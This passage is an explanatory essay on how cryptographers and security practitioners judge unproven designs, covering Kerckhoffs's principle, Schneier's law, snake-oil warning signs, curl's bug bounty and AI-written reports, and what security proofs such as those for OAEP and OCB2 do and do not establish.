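# How security communities assess unproven ideas, and whether the security mindset can be taught

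## Why unproven security ideas are hard to judge

Cryptography protects messages so that an opponent who intercepts them can neither read them nor pass off a forgery as genuine. Computer security is the wider field, which also covers the programs, machines, networks and people that handle the messages. Both fields attract a steady supply of new designs, many from outsiders. Bruce Schneier (1998), a cryptographer who then ran a consulting firm, wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that he saw about two new ciphers, or methods of encryption, from amateurs every week. Usually nobody has broken such a design when it is proposed, but there is also no way to show that it is safe.

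People who judge an unproven security idea can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is trusting or deploying an idea that later proves unsound. For example, the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a communications standard for electricity networks, went into use with a non-standard encryption scheme that the cryptographers Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves then broke. Schneier (2015) called the scheme laughably bad in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*. A false rejection is turning away an idea that is sound or would have become so. False rejections are harder to notice, because a design that nobody studies has no chance to prove its worth, and this makes it harder to weigh the two errors against each other.

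### Why testing is not enough

The natural way to judge most products is to test them. Schneier observes in *Security in the Real World* that to find out whether a word processor prints, one presses the print button and looks for a page. An encryption program can be tested the same way, by encrypting a file, checking that it is scrambled, and restoring it, but a program that passes this test may still be insecure. Schneier (1997) makes the same point in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, noting that opening a safe with the right combination does not show how it would fare against a safecracker.

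Unproven security ideas are hard to judge partly because a test samples the inputs a system might receive, while an attacker searches for the one input that makes it fail. *Bug Attacks* (Biham, Carmeli and Shamir, 2008) describes a processor that multiplies every pair of 64-bit numbers correctly except one. The chip is excellent by ordinary standards of reliability, since there are 2^128 possible pairs and most will never come up on any machine. Checking them all at a billion multiplications a second would take about 10^22 years.

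Now suppose the chip decrypts messages with RSA, a widely used scheme whose public key contains a number n. This number is the product of two secret primes, p and q, where p is the smaller. Anyone who finds p can work out the private key. To save time, many programs decrypt once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the results.

1. The attacker chooses a ciphertext C close to the square root of n, so that it lies between p and q, and arranges its final digits to contain both *a* and *b*.
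2. The target machine reduces C modulo p. This scrambles the digits, *a* and *b* almost certainly disappear, and this half of the calculation comes out right.
3. The machine reduces C modulo q. Since C is smaller than q, nothing changes. The next step squares C, which means multiplying *a* by *b*, and this half comes out wrong.
4. The attacker sees the combined output, raises it to the public exponent and subtracts C. The result is a multiple of p but not of q, so its greatest common divisor with n is p.

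The attacker needs only one message. A random 1,024-bit number would contain both *a* and *b* with a probability of about 2^-120, but the attacker builds a number that contains both. *Mathematical Police Find Security Bug*, in Science News, points out that a chipmaker will almost certainly notice an error that occurs often, so the faults that reach customers tend to be rare. Biham and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used the attack, and countermeasures exist. Their example still shows clearly that the fault random testing is least likely to find does as much damage as any other once somebody knows where it is.

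An opponent may also have planted the fault. *Testing*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of code that a saboteur hides during development and that runs only when the system receives a phrase no tester would think to type, such as "attack at dawn".

Even a system small enough to read through can be hard to judge. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gives evidence of this from cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which two parties identify each other or agree on a key. In 1982 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published a protocol with three messages. In the last message, Alice signs a fresh key and the time, encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it, and sends it to him. Because the signed part doesn't say whom Alice meant it for, Bob can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed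 part again for a third person, and pose as Alice. Martín Abadi noticed this twelve years after the protocol was published. Similarly, Gavin Lowe found a new attack in 1995 on one of Needham's own protocols, from 1978. The paper argues that ordinary programmers must cope with a computer that fails by accident ("Murphy's"), while a protocol designer has to program one that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment, because an opponent controls it.

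Unproven security ideas are hard to judge for a logical reason as well as practical ones. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observer can see that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation can establish that a system is secure. A claim that a system is secure covers everything that could happen in the future, and a system with no past incidents may still have a flaw that nobody has found. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes people who call such passwords unsafe.

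### Stating what a system is secure against

Designers make the question more manageable by narrowing it with a threat model, which states what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can see, do and spend. Schneier adds how long the protection must last. Without a threat model, "secure" has no definite meaning, and two people may disagree about a design merely because they have different attackers in mind.

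Stating exactly what a system must protect is hard in itself. Anderson and Needham report that one of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its main computers were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine checked the PIN the customer typed against the strip. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and took out the other person's money. He did not have to break the encryption, because it kept the PIN secret but did not tie it to the account.

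Even a careful threat model can have a hole that nobody could easily have foreseen. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, cites seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and some 200,000 lines of mathematical proof, and in 2013 they proved that the system kept information confidential under a stated policy. The policy did not cover timing, and four years later Spectre attacks showed that secrets could be inferred from small differences in how long a processor takes. Böhme concludes that one must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. He supports this with a catalogue of blind spots and an example of each. The examples make it a reasonable working assumption, but they do not prove it for every system, and he offers the theory for others to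 refine.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's law

It has been settled for well over a century that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's article *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set out six requirements for ciphers that an army could use in the field. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents choose and can change, stays secret. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a design must remain safe when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

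Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army that relies on a secret codebook has to distribute many copies and may lose one in any battle, so in effect only the commanders in chief could use such a system. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture, and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out its design) as the ways designs leak today. A compromised key is also far easier to replace than a compromised system. The principle does not require anyone to publish the design. Fabien Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that the designer need only treat the method as public while creating it.

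The argument for publishing comes from a second observation, that anyone, expert or beginner, can devise a cipher they cannot break themselves. Schneier wrote this in 1998, and the writer Cory Doctorow named it Schneier's law in 2004. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), Schneier claimed at most to have extended the idea from ciphers to security systems in general. He traced it back at least to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 on how many people with a slight knowledge of codebreaking felt sure they could invent an unbreakable cipher. People go wrong when they treat their own failure to break a design as evidence that it is secure. How much we learn from a failed attack depends on the attacker's skill, and a designer who overlooked a weakness while building the system is poorly placed to find it afterwards.

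A reader's comment under that post cites an example from the documentation of the email encryption program PGP. PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, invented what he thought was a brilliant cipher as a student in the early 1970s. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking. Institutions can make the same mistake. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the message within a few hours.

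### The presumption of insecurity

Kerckhoffs's principle means a designer cannot defend a design by saying that attackers will not know the method, and Schneier's law means he cannot defend it by saying that he tried to break it and failed. The design has to be tested through cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic designs, by capable people other than the designer, and they need the full details to do it well. This leads to a norm that may be called the presumption of insecurity, under which a new design counts as insecure until it has survived serious expert attack. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* states the norm as a practical rule that designers should publish everything and nobody should put the system to real use before a long and thorough review.

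How much a failed attack tells us about a design's security depends on how serious the attack was. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, recalls a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, broke the repaired version in two days, and then broke a third. The fourth version held out for the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before, because he now had a cipher without obvious flaws and a written analysis to show customers, and very likely nobody would ever look at it closely again. By comparison, Schneier estimated that cryptographers had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on DES, the American encryption standard of the time, and its stronger variant. This is one consultant's recollection, and he does not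 report that anyone later broke the fourth version. But he can still infer that 40 hours without a break is weak evidence of security, and that the three quick breaks beforehand are a reason to expect another.

The presumption is better read as a rule that designers must supply evidence of security, though it is easily mistaken for a prediction that every new design is broken. Nobody could refute that prediction, for the reason Herley gives, and it is probably false, since Schneier himself grants that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers. Under the rule, designers have less left to prove as good attackers try and fail, though some doubt always remains. Even so, a field that reasons this way accumulates demands and has trouble discarding the useless ones because, as Herley points out, a new attack can always justify an extra precaution, while no possible observation can justify dropping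 one.

### Who does the judging

Four kinds of assessor apply the presumption, each to a different decision. Academic cryptographers decide which designs to try to break. They have far more candidates than time, and by Schneier's account they favour work by respected colleagues, systems already in wide use, and anything likely to yield a publishable result. Standards bodies decide which design everyone else should build on. When the American government sought a successor to DES in the late 1990s, it had 15 candidates. A program committee, the researchers who review and select a conference's submissions, decides what enters the literature, and so what other experts are likely to read. Practitioners who find flaws in deployed systems decide where to look, and they confirm a flaw with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the claimed attack succeeds. Böhme recounts that Manfred Paul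 demonstrated attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in the 2024 round of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest.

The same people often fill several of these roles. Schneier helped design Twofish, one of the 15 candidates, and his team also published attacks on two of its rivals. Competing gave skilled people a strong motive to look for flaws in other designs, though it may look like a conflict of interest.

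All four depend on somebody noticing the flaw. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend, who was surprised that the company would post live ants to the buyer. Schneier was interested that it would send them to any address that anyone wrote on the card. He used the term "security mindset" for this habit of seeing how a system could be made to fail, and attributed it to good security professionals. Others describe it differently, and it may not be a single trait. It matters to assessment because reviewers can only weigh the attacks that occur to them.

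Schneier's blog entries tagged "security mindset" include the example of a teacher who had for fifteen years shown pupils a cipher based on a printed telephone directory. To encrypt a letter, the sender picks someone whose surname begins with it and writes down that person's number. Assuming no directory sorted by number exists, decrypting the message means searching the whole book. Then an eighth-grader proposed just calling the numbers and asking for the surnames. The teacher, who was shy about phoning strangers, had never thought of that.

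## What a proposal must state before experts study it

A pupil found the flaw in the telephone-directory cipher by luck, fifteen years after the teacher began using it. Experts who look for flaws deliberately need time. Schneier and his colleagues spent over 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher, Twofish. Giving the same attention to the two amateur ciphers Schneier saw each week would have taken about fifty people working full-time. So an expert first takes a few minutes to decide whether a proposal deserves days of study. That is too little time to judge whether the design is secure, but enough to see whether the author has supplied what an analyst would need.

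In October 1998 Schneier published *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer*, with seven pieces of advice for an unknown inventor who wants experts to look at a cipher. Together with his other writing on threat models and vague claims, this advice can be summarized as five things a proposal should contain.

### The five requirements

A proposal needs a full public specification in the notation cryptographers already use, because nobody will learn an inventor's private vocabulary. Program code is no substitute. Publishing the design rules out systems that are safe only while they are secret, and systems that look strong only because nobody has examined them. Schneier lists six systems, including the DVD cipher and the random number generator in the Netscape browser, that researchers broke within months of disclosure, though some had been widely used for years. RapidRemote, a program for controlling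 an office computer from home, advertised data encryption. According to Schneier's newsletter, the encryption had no session key and only 256 possible starting values, so an eavesdropper could have broken it by hand. Schneier also advises against patenting a cipher, because there are plenty of good free ones and few experts will work unpaid on a cipher that someone else plans to sell.

A threat model rules out designs that work only against a weaker opponent than their users face. Schneier's example is steganography, which hides a message inside something innocent, such as the fine detail of a digital picture. Some people recommended it to dissidents in countries where sending an encrypted email could itself look subversive. But the police there already suspect the sender, have the same program, and can compare the picture with the original if it came from the internet. They may also wonder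 why two people who never exchanged pictures have started to. The program may hide the data well and still fail, because the user needed to appear to have nothing to hide.

The author must also make a precise security claim that states what would count as a break and how much work it should take. For example, an author might claim that an attacker who can have a billion messages of their choice encrypted still has no faster way to find the key than trying 2^128 possibilities. Analysts can try to refute that claim, but they have little to test in a term like "military-grade", which Schneier notes is not a standard. They can also check a precise claim against the design. TriStrata said its product used a one-time pad, a method that is provably unbreakable against certain attacks if the key is truly random, as long as the message, and never reused. Schneier's firm read the public documents and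 concluded that the product did not use one, so the proofs about one-time pads did not apply to it.

Comparison with existing designs removes proposals that nobody needs. Most ciphers work by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, and Schneier remarks that almost anything is secure with enough rounds. A new cipher therefore has to offer something besides security, such as more speed or smaller hardware. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compares choosing a novel cipher over a tested one to a doctor prescribing powdered tortilla chips instead of a proven antibiotic because they might work. The author should also credit borrowed ideas, which helps readers follow the design and shows that the author knows the literature.

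The most demanding requirement is a record of the author's own attempts to break the design. Schneier wants the author to explain why the design resists each of the major known attacks, and he expects this to take months and fill a long mathematical document. He says statistical tests, which check whether the output looks random, mean little. The Twofish team broke simplified versions and variants of their cipher, which gives an idea of how far the full design is from failing. This requirement rules out inventors who expect other people to do their testing. Schneier tells of an amateur who patched his cipher and returned each time a cryptographer broke it. The amateur stopped coming after the cryptographer laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told him to take one and not return until he had found the other two attacks himself.

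### Why the number of keys settles little

Inventors often offer the number of possible keys as evidence of security. Experts give this little weight because a cipher can have a huge number of keys and still be easy to break. An old example is the substitution alphabet, which replaces each letter with another, always in the same way, so that every E might become a Q. People solve these ciphers by hand for fun. Yet the key is the order of the replacement alphabet, so there are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), which is about 4 × 10^26, or 2^88. A machine that tried 10^12 keys a second would need about 13 million years to try them all. DES had only 2^56 keys, fewer by a factor of more than five billion.

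They do it without ever trying a whole key:

1. The solver counts the symbols. In ordinary English about one letter in eight is an E and one in eleven a T, so the commonest symbols probably stand for those.
2. A frequent group of three that starts with the supposed T and ends with the supposed E is probably THE, which gives H.
3. A group that now reads TH?T is probably THAT, which gives A, and each new letter makes the next one easier to guess.

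This works because a partly correct key produces partly readable text, so the solver can check each guess separately. In a good modern cipher, though, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish.

Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much encrypted text an attacker needs before only one reasonable solution remains. This amount, the unicity distance, is the size of the key in bits divided by the redundancy of each letter. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of English prose carries only about 1.5, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. For the substitution alphabet this gives

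88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

With far fewer than 28 letters, several keys may produce sensible English. A person working by hand usually wants more than 28, because frequency counts on so short a message are unreliable.

Unicity distance is the amount of ciphertext needed to leave only one plausible solution. It does not measure the work needed to find that solution, so a short unicity distance does not make a cipher weak. Schneier gives 8.2 bytes for DES, which is even shorter than the figure for a substitution cipher. Finding a DES key by brute force means trying keys one after another, while a substitution alphabet can be worked out a letter at a time. An inventor who reports only the number of keys has addressed only brute force, and the expert still needs to know about other attacks.

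### Warning signs of snake oil

Buyers of security products face the same problem with less knowledge. Cryptographers call bad products "snake oil", after the quack medicines of a century ago, and in February 1999 Schneier listed nine signs by which to recognise them from their advertising:

- meaningless technical language
- new mathematics
- secret algorithms
- extreme ignorance of the field
- absurdly long keys
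- claims to use a one-time pad
- boasts without support
- dubious security proofs
- cracking contests

Many of these warning signs appear when one of the five requirements is missing. One company boasted of million-bit keys, although searching through 256-bit keys was already beyond anything Schneier could imagine. Interhack's *Snake Oil Warning Signs*, a guide to choosing encryption software for non-experts, has a similar list that also includes secret algorithms, one-time pads and "military grade".

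Schneier says that a bad product may show none of the signs and a good one may show several. Both have happened. His examples of suspect new mathematics include coding theory, the study of error-correcting codes, but in 2025 the American standards agency NIST chose to standardise HQC, an encryption scheme that relies on such codes. His 1999 advice to give academics a few years to understand such ideas before buying products that use them has proved more reliable than the sign itself.

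Bad products can also look respectable. In a passage that EncycloSearch reproduces, the security researcher Peter Gutmann describes a program that encrypts files with Blowfish, a well-regarded cipher, and a 128-bit key. A buyer who relied on the warning signs would have accepted it, but an analyst discovers that the program computes the key from a password of eight capital letters. There are only 26^8 such passwords, about 2 × 10^11, and the machine that needed 13 million years for the substitution alphabet could try them all in a fifth of a second. Gutmann calls this "naugahyde crypto", after an imitation leather.

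### Why an unclaimed prize is weak evidence

Companies often offer money to anyone who can break their product, then cite the unclaimed prize as proof of its strength. In December 1998, Schneier gave three reasons to distrust such evidence, and the security writer Rothke (2000), in *Can hackers crack million-dollar dare?*, agreed that these contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security.

The rules of cipher-breaking contests are usually unfair. The sponsor typically supplies an encrypted file and keeps the method secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for decrypting such a file. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed, but nobody won the prize. The main attacks need messages whose contents the attacker knows or has chosen, and an encrypted file alone provides none.

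No one knows how much work went into the attempts, either. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may all have tried the same thing, and none of them may have been competent. The prize money rarely attracts competent analysts. Schneier thought $125 an hour was a conservative rate, and at that rate $10,000 pays for two weeks, which is too little time to get through the code. The analyst may also find nothing or lose the prize to someone faster.

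How strongly an unclaimed prize suggests that a design is sound depends on how likely a weak design would be to survive the contest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert believes 5 in every 100 such designs are sound, and that a weak one would survive nine times in ten because so few capable people enter. An unclaimed prize should then raise the expert's estimate only from 5 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

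Schneier makes exceptions for some contests. The company RSA ran fair and useful contests in factoring large numbers, which worked because researchers already wanted to factor them. His own team offered $10,000 for the best analysis of Twofish. The cipher was fully public, and the contest had no fixed definition of winning. Such contests can reward good work, but he still would not use one to measure security.

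### Claims of attack and the proof of concept

Experts also have to screen claims that an existing system is broken. These are easier to settle than claims of security, for the reason Herley gives, so practitioners ask for a proof of concept. The person making the claim builds the demonstration, and the assessor only has to run it. This rules out reports based on misread code or the unchecked output of automatic scanners. Academic cryptanalysts also accept theoretical breaks, which nobody could carry out in practice but which still show that a cipher is weaker than its designers claimed. Readers have to check the reasoning behind these breaks, since there is no demonstration to run.

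Some of the best evidence on how this screen works comes from curl, a free program for transferring data. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, counted 73 real vulnerabilities (about 15 per cent), 92 ordinary bugs and 311 reports of nothing wrong among the 477 reports received in the first five and a half years. This was tolerable because the team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes. Long, well-written reports that turned out to be wrong took more time.

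Language models made such reports easy to produce. In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. On those figures, the team spent at least 30 hours of work for every real flaw, and possibly more than 200. A proof of concept did not always show that a flaw was real. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a report from May 2025 whose convincing proof of concept referred to a function that does not exist and included a faked debugging session. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts.

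The curl bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem but not all of it, because other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise. Fewer reports arrived at first. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left, still without offering rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

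Then reports increased again, but most of them were good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reports that by April 2026 they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. When a reader asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. The maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. This supports his explanation over the end of curl's bounty, although he called his poll unscientific.

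Better reports have not reduced the assessors' workload. In his weekly email of 18 May, Stenberg wrote that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project once received in two months. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg wrote that by the autumn invented reports had practically disappeared and every report involved AI to some extent. He added that a proof of concept, once a complicated part of a reporter's work, took "just a prompt or two".

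A proof of concept therefore still shows that the software misbehaves, but it no longer shows that somebody took trouble over the report. It never showed that the fault matters. In November the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an automatic scanner, many with demonstrations and proposed repairs. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs at all. The repair proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned of. The number confirmed was low partly because the team had recently raised its threshold for vulnerabilities. Many reports now describe combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. To reject such a report, the assessor needs a threat model and has to ask who would attack in this way and what they would gain.

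The same scanner helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A team that ignored machine-written reports would have missed it. Instead of ignoring such reports, curl has since 26 October asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help judge them. Stenberg accepts that attackers will also see these flaws slightly earlier.

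### Preprints

New cryptographic designs often appear first on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. The archive checks only that a paper is about cryptology and meets minimal criteria, so readers have to do most of the screening themselves. The much larger server arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, has tightened its rules in response to a flood of machine-written papers. Its computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review, The Decoder reports. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is evidence such as references to non-existent papers.

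Moderators can easily check for invented references without understanding the paper, though this catches carelessness rather than unsound ideas. Even so, the number of invented references is a difficulty. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 on four preprint servers in 2025 alone, and quotes a research integrity specialist who doubts that punishment can keep up.

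### Whether the screen judges the author or the idea

One objection is that these screens measure credentials and style. An outsider with a sound idea may not know the standard notation, and experts will look at a famous colleague's cipher before his. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that arXiv requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, which makes this preference formal. Schneier concedes that it may seem unfair for conferences to turn away designers because they are unknown.

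His reply is that unknown people can become known by breaking existing ciphers, since most conferences will publish an attack by anyone. This is a good answer because experts can check an attack much more quickly than a design, so a newcomer can earn their attention this way. Breaking ciphers also gives the newcomer the experience that Schneier thinks a designer needs. Experts do sometimes consider unusual designs. In August 1998 the presenter of FROG, one of the 15 candidates to replace DES, wrote in a newsgroup exchange with John Savard (1998) that he had known his cipher was unconventional but not how unconventional. He had not looked closely at the other candidates before arriving.

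Experts' limited time justifies some screening, but it does not show that this screen selects the right designs, and nobody counts the sound ideas it rejects. Of the things it measures, style has lost the most value, because a language model can now produce standard notation and a fluent literature survey for anyone. Assessors can respond by relying more on what they can check or on who submitted the proposal. The curl project has done some of both. Its proposed code changes must pass about 200 automatic tests before a person reviews them. For vulnerability reports, Stenberg has resisted charging a fee, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real flaws, but he suspects the project will have to rely more on reporters' reputations.

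## What a security proof establishes and what it leaves open

A proposal that passes the first screen may come with a security proof, an argument that anyone who could break the design, in a defined sense, could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Unlike testing, such a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only under certain conditions. Experts have also sometimes relied for years on a proof that was wrong.

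### How a proof turns an attacker into a solver

A proof begins with a game between an attacker and the system, and the rules of the game fix what counts as a break. Victor Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2000), describes the game that cryptographers generally accept for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt:

1. The system generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
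2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts it likes, and the system returns their decryptions.
3. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. The system picks one at random, encrypts it and returns the result, which is the target.
4. The attacker may have more ciphertexts decrypted, but not the target itself.
5. The attacker guesses which message the target contains.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the difference between its success rate and 1/2. The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. These rules deliberately give the attacker more power than it would usually have in practice, since few real systems would decrypt almost any message an attacker submitted. A scheme that is secure under these rules can be used in many larger systems without the designer having to predict what each of them might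 leak.

The proof also needs a hard problem. In the case of RSA, this is to reverse a function f that anyone can compute but that only someone with a secret can easily undo. Given a random y, the task is to find the w for which f(w) = y. The author of the proof supposes that some attacker wins the game, and builds a solver that uses this attacker as a component:

1. The solver receives y and has to find w.
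2. It plays the part of the system and hands the attacker y as the target.
3. It answers the attacker's decryption requests without having the private key.
4. It records what the attacker calculates. If the attacker wins, the solver can work out w from the record.

A winning attacker could therefore be used to reverse f, so if reversing f is infeasible, no such attacker exists. Cryptographers call this argument a reduction. The reduction is "black-box" if the solver doesn't need to know how the attacker works, so it covers unknown attacks too.

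Many proofs idealise hash functions so that the solver can answer decryption requests without the private key. Hash functions are public programs that turn an input into a random-looking string of fixed length. In the random oracle model, the author pretends that a hash function is a truly random table that everyone must consult. The solver runs the table, so it can see everything the attacker looks up. Real hash functions have no such table. Shoup accepts that a proof in this model doesn't necessarily imply anything about the real world, but he considers it good engineering to have one when every scheme with a stronger proof is too slow.

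### Three things left to trust

Even when the reduction is correct, its users have to trust the definition, the hardness assumption and the implementation.

The definition may leave out something that real attackers can do. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians and longtime critics of the field's proofs, examined definitions for digital signatures, symmetric-key encryption and other tasks in *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011). They concluded that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack. In a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, their examples of inadequate definitions include ones that ignore side channels, which are clues such as the time a device takes to run a computation. The seL4 proof had a gap of this kind. Still, cryptographers have exact definitions to argue about, and nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that does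 what its designers intend.

The hardness assumption is a belief, since nobody has proved that reversing RSA is infeasible. Cryptographers hold it because many capable people have tried to reverse RSA and failed, and public attacks have overturned similar beliefs.

The implementation matters because a proof concerns a mathematical description, while users run code on a chip. A processor that multiplies a single pair of numbers wrongly would let an attacker recover an RSA key, even though the mathematics of RSA is correct.

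### What the numbers guarantee

A reduction can be correct and still guarantee little. Suppose an attacker makes q queries and succeeds with probability e. The solver often has to guess which of the q queries is the useful one, so it succeeds with probability of only e/q. If no solver with the available computing power can succeed with a probability above 2^-128, then

e/q ≤ 2^-128, and so e ≤ q × 2^-128.

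An attacker who makes 2^60 queries succeeds with probability at most 2^60 × 2^-128 = 2^-68, or about one in 3 × 10^20, which is still comfortably small. If the assumption had been that no solver exceeds 2^-80, the same attacker might succeed with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. With 2^-60, the limit on the probability would be 1, so the proof would guarantee nothing.

Cryptographers call a reduction tight if the solver does almost as well as the attacker, and loose if it does much worse. A proof with a loose reduction may not rule out an attack, but that doesn't show that one exists. A designer who wants to keep an attacker's chance of success to 2^-128 against 2^60 queries has to start from a problem that no solver can solve with probability above 2^-188. This usually means longer keys and slower encryption.

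### OAEP: a wrong proof of a sound scheme

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing a message before applying f. The version that uses RSA became the industry standard. Shoup suggests that it became popular partly because many people believed somebody had proved it secure in the full game.

OAEP uses two hash functions, G and H. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message x, picks a random string r, and calculates

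s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by the zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s followed by t).

XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same string twice restores the original. The recipient reverses f, recovers r and then x, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. The proof relied on the idea that nobody could make an acceptable ciphertext without looking up G(r) and H(s). A solver who watched the lookups could then decrypt it without the private key.

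Shoup found an exception. The system itself looks up G(r) when it makes the target. If an attacker can change s and t together so that r stays the same, the new ciphertext is valid and uses the same G(r), which the attacker never has to look up. Suppose the attacker flips one bit of the hidden message this way. The new ciphertext differs from the target, so the system must decrypt it under step 4 of the game, and the attacker then flips the bit back to get the target message. The solver has no record of the lookup, so it cannot answer the decryption request and the reduction fails.

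Normally f hides s and t too well for an attacker to alter them like this. Shoup could not produce a hard-to-reverse f that allowed it, but he constructed a hypothetical mathematical world in which one exists. A black-box reduction would have to work in that world too, so none can prove OAEP secure for every f. Bellare and Rogaway had proved security only in a weaker game without step 4. They claimed without proof that their result implied stronger security.

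The error stood for six years, until Shoup posted his paper in November 2000. He also offered a repaired scheme, OAEP+, which replaces the zeros with a hash of r and x, and gave a full proof for it. *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000), which reached the preprint archive nine days later, proved that OAEP is secure when f is RSA. The proof depends on special algebraic properties of RSA. Shoup had already proved OAEP secure for one variant of RSA, and he wrote that the scheme was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Users of the standard had lost their original reason for trusting it, but nobody had found an attack.

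The new proofs were loose, this time in the solver's running time. For OAEP+, the solver may have to try every lookup of G with every lookup of H. If an attacker makes 2^60 of each, the solver may have to compute f for 2^120 pairs. Shoup conceded that for 1,024-bit RSA such a solver would be no faster than the best known factoring methods, so its existence would not contradict the assumption that RSA is hard to invert. The reduction by Fujisaki and colleagues is even less efficient.

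### OCB2: a wrong proof of a broken scheme

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption. It uses a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time, to encrypt a longer message and attach a tag that reveals any tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and the international standards organisation ISO adopted it in 2009. At the end of October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu announced in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker could forge messages after seeing a single encryption. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying".

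The flaw in OCB2 is simple enough to follow by hand. OCB2 first encrypts a number that the sender uses only once, which gives a secret value L. It then derives a mask for each block from L, using 2L for the first block, 4L for the second, and so on. Addition here means XOR, so adding a value to itself gives zero. For an ordinary block, OCB2 adds the mask both before and after applying the cipher E. For the last block and the tag, it adds the mask only before. Rogaway had proved this combination safe provided that no mask is used in both ways. An attacker can break this condition by shortening a message so that a block the sender treated as ordinary becomes the receiver's last block.

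Let ℓ be the fixed block that OCB2 uses to record the length of a full block.

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, ℓ and any known block M. The results are C1 = 2L + E(2L + ℓ) and C2 = M + E(4L + ℓ).
2. The attacker sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, C1 + ℓ, with the tag M + C2 and the sender's original number.
3. The receiver treats this block as the last one and adds E(2L + ℓ) to it. What remains is the message 2L + ℓ.
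4. The receiver checks the tag. For a one-block message the tag's mask is 4L + 2L, so the correct tag is E(4L + 2L + 2L + ℓ). The two copies of 2L cancel and leave E(4L + ℓ), which equals M + C2. The receiver accepts the forgery.

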